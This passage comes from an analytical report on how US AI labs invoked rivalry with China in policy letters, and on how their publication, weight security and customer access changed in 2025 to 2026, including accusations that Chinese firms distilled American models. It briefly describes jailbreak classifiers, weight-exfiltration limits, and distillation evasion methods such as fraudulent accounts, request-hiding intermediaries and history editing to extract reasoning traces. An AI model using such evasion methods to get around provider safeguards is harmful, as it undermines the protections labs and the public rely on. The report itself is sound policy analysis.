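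This request could have affected disclosure more than anything OpenAI wrote about spies. Later in 2025, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish their safety documents. If Congress had already granted the exemption, a company in the partnership might not have had to comply. OpenAI complained about the burden of many different laws and did not argue that publishing such documents would help China, so this is not a national-security rationale for secrecy. But a company's argument about China can lead to less disclosure even if the company never mentions disclosure.

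OpenAI's case on infrastructure was simpler and had nothing to do with what labs publish. It wrote that hundreds of billions of dollars were available for AI projects, and that the money would go to CCP-backed projects if America did not build quickly. It wanted tax credits, faster permits and a law, as ambitious as the one that created the interstate highways, to expand power lines and gas pipelines.

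Platformer pointed out that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek's success to justify policies they had wanted before DeepSeek was well known. The record supports this in Meta's case.

### Meta and the case for open weights

Platformer obtained Meta's letter and found that most of it defended open models. Meta wrote that they were "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China". It argued that export controls on them would let companies like DeepSeek set the standard on which the world builds, and that authoritarian values would then spread with the technology.

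Meta had made nearly the same argument to the NTIA a year earlier. In 2024 it said restrictions would leave a vacuum for "other countries" to fill, and in 2025 it named China and that country's best-known AI company. The policy Meta wanted was the same. OpenAI's letters may suggest that naming China went together with a turn toward secrecy, but Meta named China without turning toward secrecy.

An open model can keep other countries from depending on Chinese AI, as Meta argued, but China can download it too. Platformer noted that Meta did not mention the researchers who had used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military. Meta would presumably answer that China gains little because it has good models of its own, a claim that became easier to believe after DeepSeek released R1. The argument for open models was still in use in July 2026, when large American technology companies signed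 an open letter warning that limits on open-weight models would drive users to Chinese ones (Chow 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*).

### Anthropic and the stolen model

Anthropic (2025) sent its letter to OSTP on March 6, a week before OpenAI sent its own. Anthropic's letter contains the recommendations that Amodei summarised at the Council on Foreign Relations and explains how the theft of a model would weaken American controls on chips.

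A Chinese company that steals a model's weights benefits from the chips that trained the model without owning them. Anthropic concluded that one such theft could "significantly harm the entire export control regime".

Suppose that training a model takes 50,000 chips for 100 days, or 5 million chip-days. A thief who ran the stolen copy on 2,000 chips for a year would use 730,000 chip-days, about a seventh as much. But training a successor would take the thief at least another 5 million chip-days, and the controls would still hinder it. The theft would move the thief forward by one model, which would harm the controls but not undo them. How much harm it did would depend on how soon that model was out of date and whether it could help design the next one. Anthropic expected AI with the intellectual abilities of a Nobel Prize winner as early as late 2026, so it had reason to take seriously the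 possibility that a stolen model could help design its successor.

Anthropic also asked the government to stop sales of the H20 chip to China, which were still allowed. The H20 is worse than the best chips at training a model from scratch but very good at generating text with a finished one, which is what a thief would need to use a stolen model. Anthropic discussed chip sales and model theft in separate parts of its letter, but each makes the other more dangerous.

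Anthropic made eight requests on lab security. Most were for government action, and none would have labs publish less. Anthropic wanted intelligence agencies to exchange information about threats with the labs, watch rival countries' AI projects more closely and give lab employees security clearances faster. It wanted NIST, the federal standards agency, to write security standards for the computers that train and run models, and technical standards for keeping weights encrypted even while a model is running. It also asked for a study of what security very autonomous models might need. The government would put pressure on labs mainly through procurement, since it could demand better security from companies that sell to it.

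In its conclusion, Anthropic asked the administration to encourage companies "to share more information about how they develop and test their models" and about how they protect those models from theft. It hoped the companies would arrive at a common standard. Anthropic had disclosure to the federal government in mind, which is not a promise of openness to everyone, but its request is very different from arguing that labs should say less because of China.

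Anthropic recommended export restrictions on "certain model weights", without specifying which. In 2023 it had already suggested that the government track exports of the weights and code of advanced models. Export restrictions on weights are hard to reconcile with open release, because a lab that lets everyone download a model exports it to every country.

The letter still warned about misuse, but called it a threat to national security. Anthropic reported that R1 had answered most of its questions about making biological weapons, even when the wording showed a clear intent to do harm. It said the government therefore needed to be able to test models for threats to national security. Platformer compared the company to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter, with AI risk as the pill. The comparison seems fair. A terrorist with a biological weapon is a danger to national security, but labs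 had called this danger misuse in 2023, and an administration that disliked talk of safety was more likely to listen to a warning about national security.

### Google and the roadmap for adversaries

Of the four companies, Google came closest to saying that it should disclose less for national security reasons. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) includes a short passage on "overbroad disclosure requirements", such as those it saw in the European Union. Google wanted the US government to oppose any rule that would make companies reveal trade secrets, let competitors copy their products, or give adversaries "a roadmap" for getting around a model's protections.

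This sentence gives a national-security reason for secrecy alongside two commercial ones. The security reason is sound for some information, such as exactly how a filter recognises dangerous questions, because someone who knows this can look for questions the filter will miss. The reason is much weaker for a model's size or the sources of its training data, which mainly interest competitors. Google did not say which disclosures it had in mind, so the security reason could appear to justify keeping secrets that matter only commercially.

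It is also unclear whether the adversaries are states. Google did not name any, and they could include criminals who misuse a model by tricking it into helping with a cyberattack. Google's two references to China both concern patents. It worried that the US patent office was granting AI patents by mistake, and that foreign owners, some of them Chinese, could use those patents to sue American companies and obtain "highly sensitive technical information" in court. This concern links China to the exposure of company secrets, but Google's proposed remedy was a quicker way to challenge patents.

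Google preferred voluntary disclosure through model cards and technical reports, which it called an industry norm. The norm was loose, since Google itself was late with the safety documentation for Gemini 2.5. Google also thought that a company should demonstrate dangerous capabilities to its home government, and that other governments should accept the results. It presented this as a way to avoid repeating tests in each market, but it would also mean that fewer governments examined each model.

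| Company | What it used China or unnamed adversaries to argue for | What it wanted on disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training on copyrighted work, relief from state laws, faster building, export controls | Protection for what labs tell the government; both open and closed models |
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls, export limits on some weights, help with lab security | More information from labs, chiefly for the government |
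| Google | Easier challenges to patents; limits on compulsory disclosure | Voluntary model cards and reports |
| Meta, as quoted by Platformer | No export controls on open models | Publication of weights |

### The Action Plan and OpenAI's next letter

The White House released its plan on July 23, 2025. The summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) covers topics including chip manufacturing, free speech, biosecurity, and support for open-source AI and national security assessments.

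The administration sided with Meta on open models. In its plan, which Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models* reprints with comments, it praised them because start-ups can use them without depending on one supplier, and because many businesses and governments hold sensitive data that they cannot send to a closed model's owner. The administration also saw "geostrategic value" in them, according to Semafor. Officials had been uneasy about reports that Chinese researchers used Llama for military purposes, and about American start-ups using DeepSeek's model. They concluded that the world needed more American open models, which made competition with China an official reason for publishing weights.

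The plan is closer to what Anthropic and OpenAI had requested on lab security. It directs defence, homeland security and intelligence officials, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to help leading developers protect their work from hackers and disloyal employees. The White House wrote about balancing the spread of advanced AI against national security, but it neither told companies what to withhold nor set a mandatory security standard for them.

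OpenAI (2025) wrote to OSTP again on October 27. By the same method of counting, this letter refers to China eight times in roughly 4,800 words, or 1.7 times per 1,000, down from 6.1 in March. It never mentions the CCP, and the word "misuse" is still absent. All eight references are about energy, manufacturing or raw materials. China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51, and OpenAI wanted the United States to build 100 a year to close what it called the "electron gap". OpenAI wrote nothing about Chinese espionage, although it had asked for classified intelligence on Chinese spies seven months earlier. This suggests that its references to China depended on what it needed from the government at the time.

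OpenAI even asked for looser controls in one area. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export, even inside the United States. OpenAI wanted a general permission that would let staff it had vetted do safety work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks without waiting for a licence. It would probably have been slower to ask for this if its first concern had been keeping knowledge from foreign states.

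The October letter contains OpenAI's plainest request for secrecy. It asked Congress or the administration to exempt sensitive technical data that companies volunteer to CAISI from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request federal records. In March OpenAI had asked for "strong protections" without saying against whom, but the October letter made clear that they would keep the data from the public. The law already protects trade secrets, so a new exemption would matter mainly for other technical data, which could include safety test results. OpenAI argued, without mentioning China, that companies would share more with the government if they knew the information would stay there.

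## What changed in disclosure and security during 2025

While AI companies were writing to Washington about China, several also changed what they published, how they guarded their models and whom they served. These decisions are better evidence of what the companies cared about than the letters are, because a company gives up little by sending a letter, while holding back a paper can drive researchers away and refusing a customer loses money.

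### Slower publication at Google DeepMind

In 2023 Google told its researchers to share papers only after it had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules again. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, and the newspaper's sources said the aim was to protect the company's edge in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, adds that the lab imposed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers. Studies that might expose weaknesses in a product or give away commercially valuable techniques also became harder to publish.

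The reported reason for DeepMind's six-month embargo on papers is commercial. DeepMind told the Financial Times that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the field. It was competing with OpenAI as well as DeepSeek, and the embargo delays both companies' access to a paper by the same six months.

An embargo works only if the ideas stay inside the company. Nolan cites Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks where AI researchers and engineers work, which found that 60% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 joined three American rivals (25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI). They presumably remembered which methods had worked. People at top labs have told the journalist Reed Albergotti that staff move so quickly that companies might as well publish their research. If they are right, the embargo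 is hardest on those who can't afford to hire DeepMind's researchers, such as universities.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, called DeepMind's new rules the end of an era of openness. She found it hard to imagine the lab releasing something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as readily under the new rules. Her example may not fit, because the reported embargo covered sensitive work on generative AI, and AlphaFold is a scientific tool. But she was right that the rules would leave people outside the big labs worse off.

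The restrictions may also have made it harder for DeepMind to hire and keep staff. The company hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. Current and former employees also mentioned low morale, rivals' pay and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public, so the effect of the rules is uncertain.

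In a January 2026 interview, Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, blamed "so much commercial pressure" for the decline in open sharing, which he called a shame but understandable (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). Less than a year earlier, he had co-written Google's essay saying that democracies should lead in AI, but he did not use that argument to explain the decline. He added that it might be good if AI advanced less quickly, which is close to Anthropic's reason for secrecy in 2023.

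### Stronger locks at Anthropic and OpenAI

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections of its third AI Safety Level, ASL-3, which it had never applied before. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* cites the danger of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company requires these protections for a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such a weapon. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could not rule it out because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some related tests.

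Some of the protections limit what users can get from the model. Separate language models, called Constitutional Classifiers, check questions and answers and block a narrow range of dangerous information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, ways of wording requests that reliably get around a model's safeguards.

Other protections guard the weights, since a thief who had them could run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights and allowing only approved software on staff computers. It also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights took up 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would need more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second,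 giving the lab far longer to notice. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time.

Anthropic aimed these controls at sophisticated non-state attackers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May 14, reserves protection against theft by states for the fourth level. A model would need that protection if it could dramatically speed up AI development, and probably also if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state with its weapons programme.

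Two months before the release, Dario Amodei warned in Washington that Chinese spies might already be stealing American labs' secrets. Anthropic's new protections were not mainly designed to stop such spies, which shows that its formal reason for guarding its weights was still misuse, as it had been in 2023. This does not necessarily contradict Amodei's warning, because he was asking for the government's help against the spies.

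Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a longer report on the measures, also omits which weapons scenarios the company had prioritised, because the details might encourage someone to try them. This is one of the clearest explanations any lab gave in these years for withholding information to prevent misuse. Tighter security also led Anthropic to publish more, since the report describes many of the defences, partly so that other companies can copy them.

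In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal security. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), people close to the company described stricter controls on sensitive information and closer vetting of staff, and said the work had sped up after DeepSeek released R1 in January. The Decoder reported that OpenAI kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved an internet connection, introduced biometric access controls and made its data centres harder to enter. It also reported that employees could see only the projects they were cleared for, a practice called "information tenting".

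The link to DeepSeek came from unnamed sources. OpenAI said publicly that it was not responding to any particular breach and was investing in security and privacy "as we seek to lead the industry", according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. City AM also pointed to a commercial motive, since investors valued OpenAI at nearly $300 billion and a leak of its weights, designs or training data could reduce that value.

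DeepSeek can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI had already limited discussion of o1 to colleagues with access to the project, a practice called tenting, and it announced o1 four months before R1 came out. Internal compartments also would not have stopped the distillation that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of, because distillation doesn't require access to the company's offices or files. R1 may have made executives more willing to pay for security they already wanted.

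OpenAI was withholding this information from its own employees, and the public had never had it. In some ways, Leopold Aschenbrenner had asked for this in 2024.

### Caution at Meta and open weights from OpenAI

In his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said the benefits of superintelligence should reach the world as broadly as possible, but he promised to be careful about open-sourcing because of "novel safety concerns." That phrase could mean misuse or models that people cannot control, and he did not say which. He did not cite China as a reason in that passage, although a year earlier he had argued at length that closing American models would not keep them from China.

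The letter did not announce that Meta would withhold any particular model, and Nolan read it only as a sign that the company might be preparing to release less. A year later, Zuckerberg was again arguing for open source, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026). PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* counted 16 uses of "open source" and eight of "national security" in his August 2026 essay.

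Within a week of Zuckerberg's 2025 letter, OpenAI moved in the opposite direction by releasing gpt-oss on August 5. It was the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2 and came in two sizes that people could run on their own devices. Sam Altman said he was excited for the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States", according to Axios' *OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China* (2025).

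OpenAI expected open models to spread American influence through the people who used them. *The Prompt*, a newsletter from its policy staff, lists this as the models' "geopolitical upside". When many developers use the same tools, each improvement makes the tools more useful and attracts more developers. In *Open weights and AI for all*, OpenAI said it would offer gpt-oss to governments so that they could build their AI systems on "US-led rails". Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that if American companies fell behind, Chinese firms could dominate with open models designed to run best on Huawei's chips.

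OpenAI used competition with China to defend releasing gpt-oss, as Meta had done for open models in its letter to the White House. If OpenAI had regarded China mainly as a reason for secrecy, it would have had a strong argument against the release.

When OpenAI released its open model, it kept its most valuable intellectual property private, as Goldman (2025) points out in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*. This fits the tighter security reported four weeks earlier, since a company can give away a model it doesn't need to protect and still guard the methods behind its next one. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to release something, because developers could already download capable Chinese models for free.

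### Customers that Anthropic turned away

On September 4, 2025, Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies from using its models, regardless of where the companies operated. Its terms of service already excluded customers in China and some other regions, but companies based there had been getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. The new rule covers any business that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an excluded region. For example, a Singaporean firm would lose access if a Beijing company owned 60% of it. The Decoder named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies the rule could affect.

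Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives a national-security reason for the restrictions. Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and Anthropic thought companies would find this hard to resist even when they worked abroad. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reports that Anthropic wanted to prevent an American adversary from advancing in AI and feared that subsidiaries would help with military uses. Anthropic also worried that the subsidiaries could use distillation to speed up development of their own models.

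Anthropic's rule against selling AI to Chinese firms clearly links withholding to rivalry with China. An Anthropic executive discussed the expected loss of revenue with the Financial Times, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The loss is some evidence that Anthropic is sincere, though the rule also protects it from competitors that might copy its models. Semafor overstated the change by calling it the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, since Anthropic's own terms already excluded customers there.

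But Anthropic withheld a service rather than information. Its papers and safety reports stayed public, so Chinese engineers could still read them. The rule also depends on knowing who the customer is, so a company could try to get around it by opening accounts in other people's names.

Six days later, Anthropic used China to argue for more disclosure. Jack Clark, a co-founder and the head of policy, had testified to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. His written answers to its members, *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), call for AI development transparent enough for the public and governments to see what models can do. Clark criticised DeepSeek for having no public safety policy and for not disclosing how it tested its models before release.

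Clark also published test results that few companies would share about a competitor. Anthropic had put 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons to a version of R1, which refused four of them. Two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. This was better than R1, but refusing about half the questions fell short of a committee member's statement that American models consistently refuse. Clark wanted the government to run such tests using confidential methods, so that developers could not prepare their models for them. He saw competition with China as a reason to tell the public more about models, but not about the tests themselves.

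### Measuring disclosure

The best measure of whether companies became less open overall is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford-led team has published three times. It scores each company and its flagship model on 100 questions, with one point for each adequate disclosure. In 2025, 34 questions covered what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 covered the model itself, and 36 covered its distribution and use.

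Developers earn points for openness rather than good conduct. A developer that doesn't know how much energy its training used can still earn a point by saying so and naming the cloud company that does know. Two researchers score each question independently, and in 2025 they agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies can then contest their results, and in 2025 this raised the average score by almost 10 points.

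| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of these four | 44.5 | 51.8 | 38.3 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| Number of companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |

Several earlier scores in the table are calculated from the changes Wan and colleagues report. In one passage they give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 for 2025, but only 46 and 31 are consistent with the overall average they report.

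The rise in 2024 came partly from a change in how the researchers collected information. In 2023 they looked for what companies had already published. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), they asked 19 companies to submit reports, and 14 did. On average, a company disclosed new information on more than 16 of the 100 questions.

The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret because the researchers rewrote the test. Fifty-five questions were new, 36 were altered versions of old ones and nine stayed the same. Some became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for describing its model's abilities in general terms, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Anthropic was also at a disadvantage because it wrote its own report in 2024 but the researchers compiled the one for 2025. On average, reports the researchers compiled scored about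 half as much as those that companies wrote themselves.

Harder questions can't fully explain the results, though. IBM rose from 64 points to 95 on the new test, and the start-up Writer rose from 56 to 72. Some companies also stopped disclosing facts they had disclosed before. In 2024 OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power and described how it enforced its rules against misuse. In 2025 it named no provider and said much less about enforcement. Meta had said that it trained an earlier model on 16,000 chips, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours of use, and it published no technical report. So Meta was already disclosing less before Zuckerberg wrote that it would have to be careful.

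The researchers also recorded why companies refused to answer, which is better evidence about motives than the scores. Anthropic gave the same explanation for 27 questions, saying that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google's explanations were more varied. It said details of its training data could help someone poison that data with harmful material. It worried mainly that disclosing its computing power could let competitors work out its methods, and added that "bad actors" might learn enough to find security weaknesses.

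Wan and colleagues do not report that either company cited China or national security as a reason for withholding information. This is more telling because companies were responding to the researchers between May and September 2025, shortly after both had written to the White House about adversaries. When asked directly why they would not disclose a fact, they mostly gave commercial reasons.

Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, said how they protected their model weights from theft, which counts against the idea that security requires silence. An earlier study had found that 11 of the 16 companies that promised the White House to protect their weights had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. Wan and colleagues think companies can describe such measures with little or no loss of security.

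### Redactions under California law

On September 29, 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, a law on frontier AI. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that break it, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025). The law requires companies to publish information about their models but lets them leave some of it out.

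Companies may redact material to protect trade secrets or US national security, among other grounds, so commercial and national-security concerns became separate legal reasons for withholding parts of the same document. They may remove only as much as those grounds make necessary, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). For example, a developer that tested whether its model could help make a virus might remove the exact test questions to protect public safety, and a description of how it trained the model to protect a trade secret. It would then have to describe and justify what it had removed.

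This rule requires more of a company than the half-sentence OpenAI gave about GPT-4 in 2023. If companies follow it carefully, readers will see which reason they give for each omission. But readers still can't see the missing text, and a company may prefer to cite national security when it is also protecting its profits. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but that ban may not apply when a company gives a reason that is true but secondary.

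The exemptions matter less than they might, because the law does not require labs to disclose most of what they hide. The law firm ZwillGen lists what a report on a new model must contain, including its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say whether outsiders took part. The list does not include the model's size, its training data or the computing power used to train it, so a company can keep those secret without giving a reason.

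Companies must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may pass them to legislators, the governor or the federal government, but must first consider the risks to the company's trade secrets and to national security, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).

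## Federal distillation warnings and limits on access, 2026

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the CCP that DeepSeek was still distilling OpenAI's models, an accusation it had left out of both its 2025 letters to the White House. In its memo to the committee, OpenAI called this "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, according to Bloomberg's account in the Taipei Times (2026). By September, three US security agencies were making much the same accusation against six Chinese companies.

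### What the labs reported

OpenAI wrote that accounts linked to DeepSeek's staff had hidden where their requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written software to collect the answers automatically. In January 2025, OpenAI had complained mainly about its intellectual property, but now it also described dangers to national security. It said that DeepSeek's chatbot censored answers about Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre, and that copied models often lost the original's safeguards, which made them easier to misuse in biology or chemistry. In raising the loss of safeguards, OpenAI was presenting the older misuse rationale to a committee that focuses on China.

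FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, presents the memo as new evidence, though the new material was OpenAI's description of an internal review, which readers could not verify.

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) was more specific, accusing three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

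| Developer | Exchanges | Abilities it was after, according to Anthropic | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, inoffensive replies to political questions | Data attached to requests, which led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Using tools, coding, operating a computer, vision | Data attached to requests, which matched the public profiles of senior staff |
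| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and using tools | Data attached to requests, network details and the company's public product plans |

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model.

Anthropic said it was publishing its account "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but outsiders could check very little of it. MiniMax's public product plans could confirm only the timing. Anthropic gave an approximate example of a suspicious request but had good reasons not to publish its logs, which contain customers' data and which copiers could use to learn which signals to avoid. Still, the post is better evidence than OpenAI's memo, because in it Anthropic named companies, gave numbers and said that in some cases other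 firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

DeepSeek, the company that worried Washington most, accounts for less than 1% of these exchanges. Even if it had used all of its 150,000 exchanges, they could have supplied less than a fifth of a dataset the size of the 800,000 examples it used in training R1.

Anthropic was concerned that copied models were unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards against bioweapons and cyberattacks, and that authoritarian governments could put them to military use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the leading labs' joint safety body, also emphasizes the loss of safeguards. That argument is weaker than it looks, because a Chinese developer that builds a model entirely by itself can leave out safeguards too. Distillation matters here mainly because it lets dangerous abilities spread sooner.

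Anthropic also cited distillation to defend export controls on chips. It argued that if Chinese labs' progress came partly from distillation, that progress did not show that the controls had failed. It added that distillation on this scale itself requires advanced chips.

### Washington takes up the accusation

On April 23, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic had used the phrase "industrial-scale campaigns" two months earlier.

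The State Department then sent a cable telling its diplomats to warn other governments about models distilled from American ones. Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* reports that the cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the same three companies Anthropic had named. The government may have had its own intelligence, but it was using the labs' wording and their list of companies.

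Kratsios warned that the copiers could sell products that seemed to match American ones on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Products that only seem to match are a commercial threat, but they would be less useful to the Chinese military than models that really do.

People also disagreed about what the offence was. The Frontier Model Forum objected to malicious actors copying a model's abilities without its safety measures. The think tank CNAS (2026) defines adversarial distillation as unauthorised copying that benefits a foreign adversary or companies the adversary controls. An American start-up that did what MiniMax is accused of would fall outside that definition, although it would do the same commercial harm to Anthropic.

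In June Anthropic wrote to lawmakers about a larger campaign, in which it said operators affiliated with Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5. According to Lawfare, Anthropic warned that such copying would turn American research spending into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors" and help China's army. Anthropic was combining the commercial and national-security rationales, since the research spending was largely its own and its rivals'.

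### The September advisory

On September 8 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed the extraction, and the agencies did not explain how they reached it.

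They wrote that the methods of evasion combined shared subscriptions, requests spread over many suppliers, and intermediaries that conceal the real customer. They also wrote that DeepSeek had distilled American models to train R1 and V3. This went further than OpenAI's public statements in January 2025, and it contradicts DeepSeek's statement to the referees at Nature if the training material included OpenAI's reasoning examples.

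The section on attribution lists companies, American models and the skills taken from them. It contains no logs, sample outputs or comparisons between models that would let a reader test the claims. Intelligence agencies often have to protect their sources, so this omission doesn't mean they had no evidence. But some of the details are puzzling.

According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but most of the listed models are newer. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September, after the period the agencies gave. The most likely explanation is that the agencies also meant later versions of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek updated during 2025. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps one smaller model on the list are old enough to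 have contributed to the original R1, whose release shook the stock market.

Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. It is hard to see how using a free model amounts to stealing restricted abilities.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it left out the true cost of the data DeepSeek had distilled. Buying that data would not have added much, since ten billion tokens at o1-preview's price would cost $600,000, about a tenth of the quoted figure. The agencies have a better case if they meant the money American labs had spent making their models good enough to copy.

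Their boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the number of requests shows how hard a company tried to copy, and is only weak evidence of how much it learned.

The agencies recommended that American labs watch for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find with each other and with cloud companies, and "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers so that the answers are less useful for training. None of this involves publishing less research, but altering responses means secretly withholding better answers, including from any ordinary customer a lab wrongly suspects. In April, Toner (2026) had pointed out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that many measures against distillation are likely to flag legitimate users as well.

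In October, Anthropic stopped customers from editing parts of a conversation's history, a practice that had helped copiers extract reasoning traces, and separated its older models from its newer ones, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. In May 2025, Anthropic had referred only vaguely to misuse when explaining why it summarized reasoning traces. By October, it was openly limiting what customers could do with the traces because of distillation.

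### Beijing's answers

China's government both denied the accusation and defended the practice. In July, after American officials threatened sanctions, China's Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the claims lacked any actual evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. These positions are compatible, since distillation can be common without having happened in this case, but the defense makes the denial sound less important.

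China's Ministry of Commerce answered the September advisory within a day. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), it called distillation a neutral technique and accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect "certain companies and capital". It also objected to the American labs' terms of service, which exclude whole countries, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

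The ministry had a point about the companies' interests, since Anthropic and OpenAI would both gain if customers came to regard cheaper Chinese models as stolen goods. But it treated all distillation alike. Anthropic's complaint concerned false accounts and broken contracts, which are not involved when someone trains a model on the outputs of an open-weight model whose licence allows it.

China's foreign ministry said the country's AI came from self-reliance. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that the ministry did not address the claims about individual companies, and that the companies were not known to have rebutted them either. Moonshot and MiniMax had also not immediately answered reporters' questions about the State Department's cable in April. Their silence is weak evidence of guilt, because a company facing possible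 sanctions has reasons to say nothing even if it is innocent.

### How much did distillation matter?

In October the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, published a report on the campaigns, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The report puts the total at 44.8 million or more exchanges with Claude, which is the sum of the 16 million Anthropic claimed in February and the 28.8 million it claimed in June. SCSP warned that nobody had independently verified Anthropic's claims. It did not estimate how much of China's progress came from distillation because, it said, benchmark scores cannot separate that progress from what Chinese engineers achieved themselves.

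SCSP's chart of the gap between the two countries gives some clues. It uses an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 benchmarks, and most of the values are approximate.

| Date | American lead in index points |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | about 26 |
| January 2025 | about 3 |
| November 2025 | about 9 |
| Fable 5 against Kimi K3, mid-2026 | 5 |

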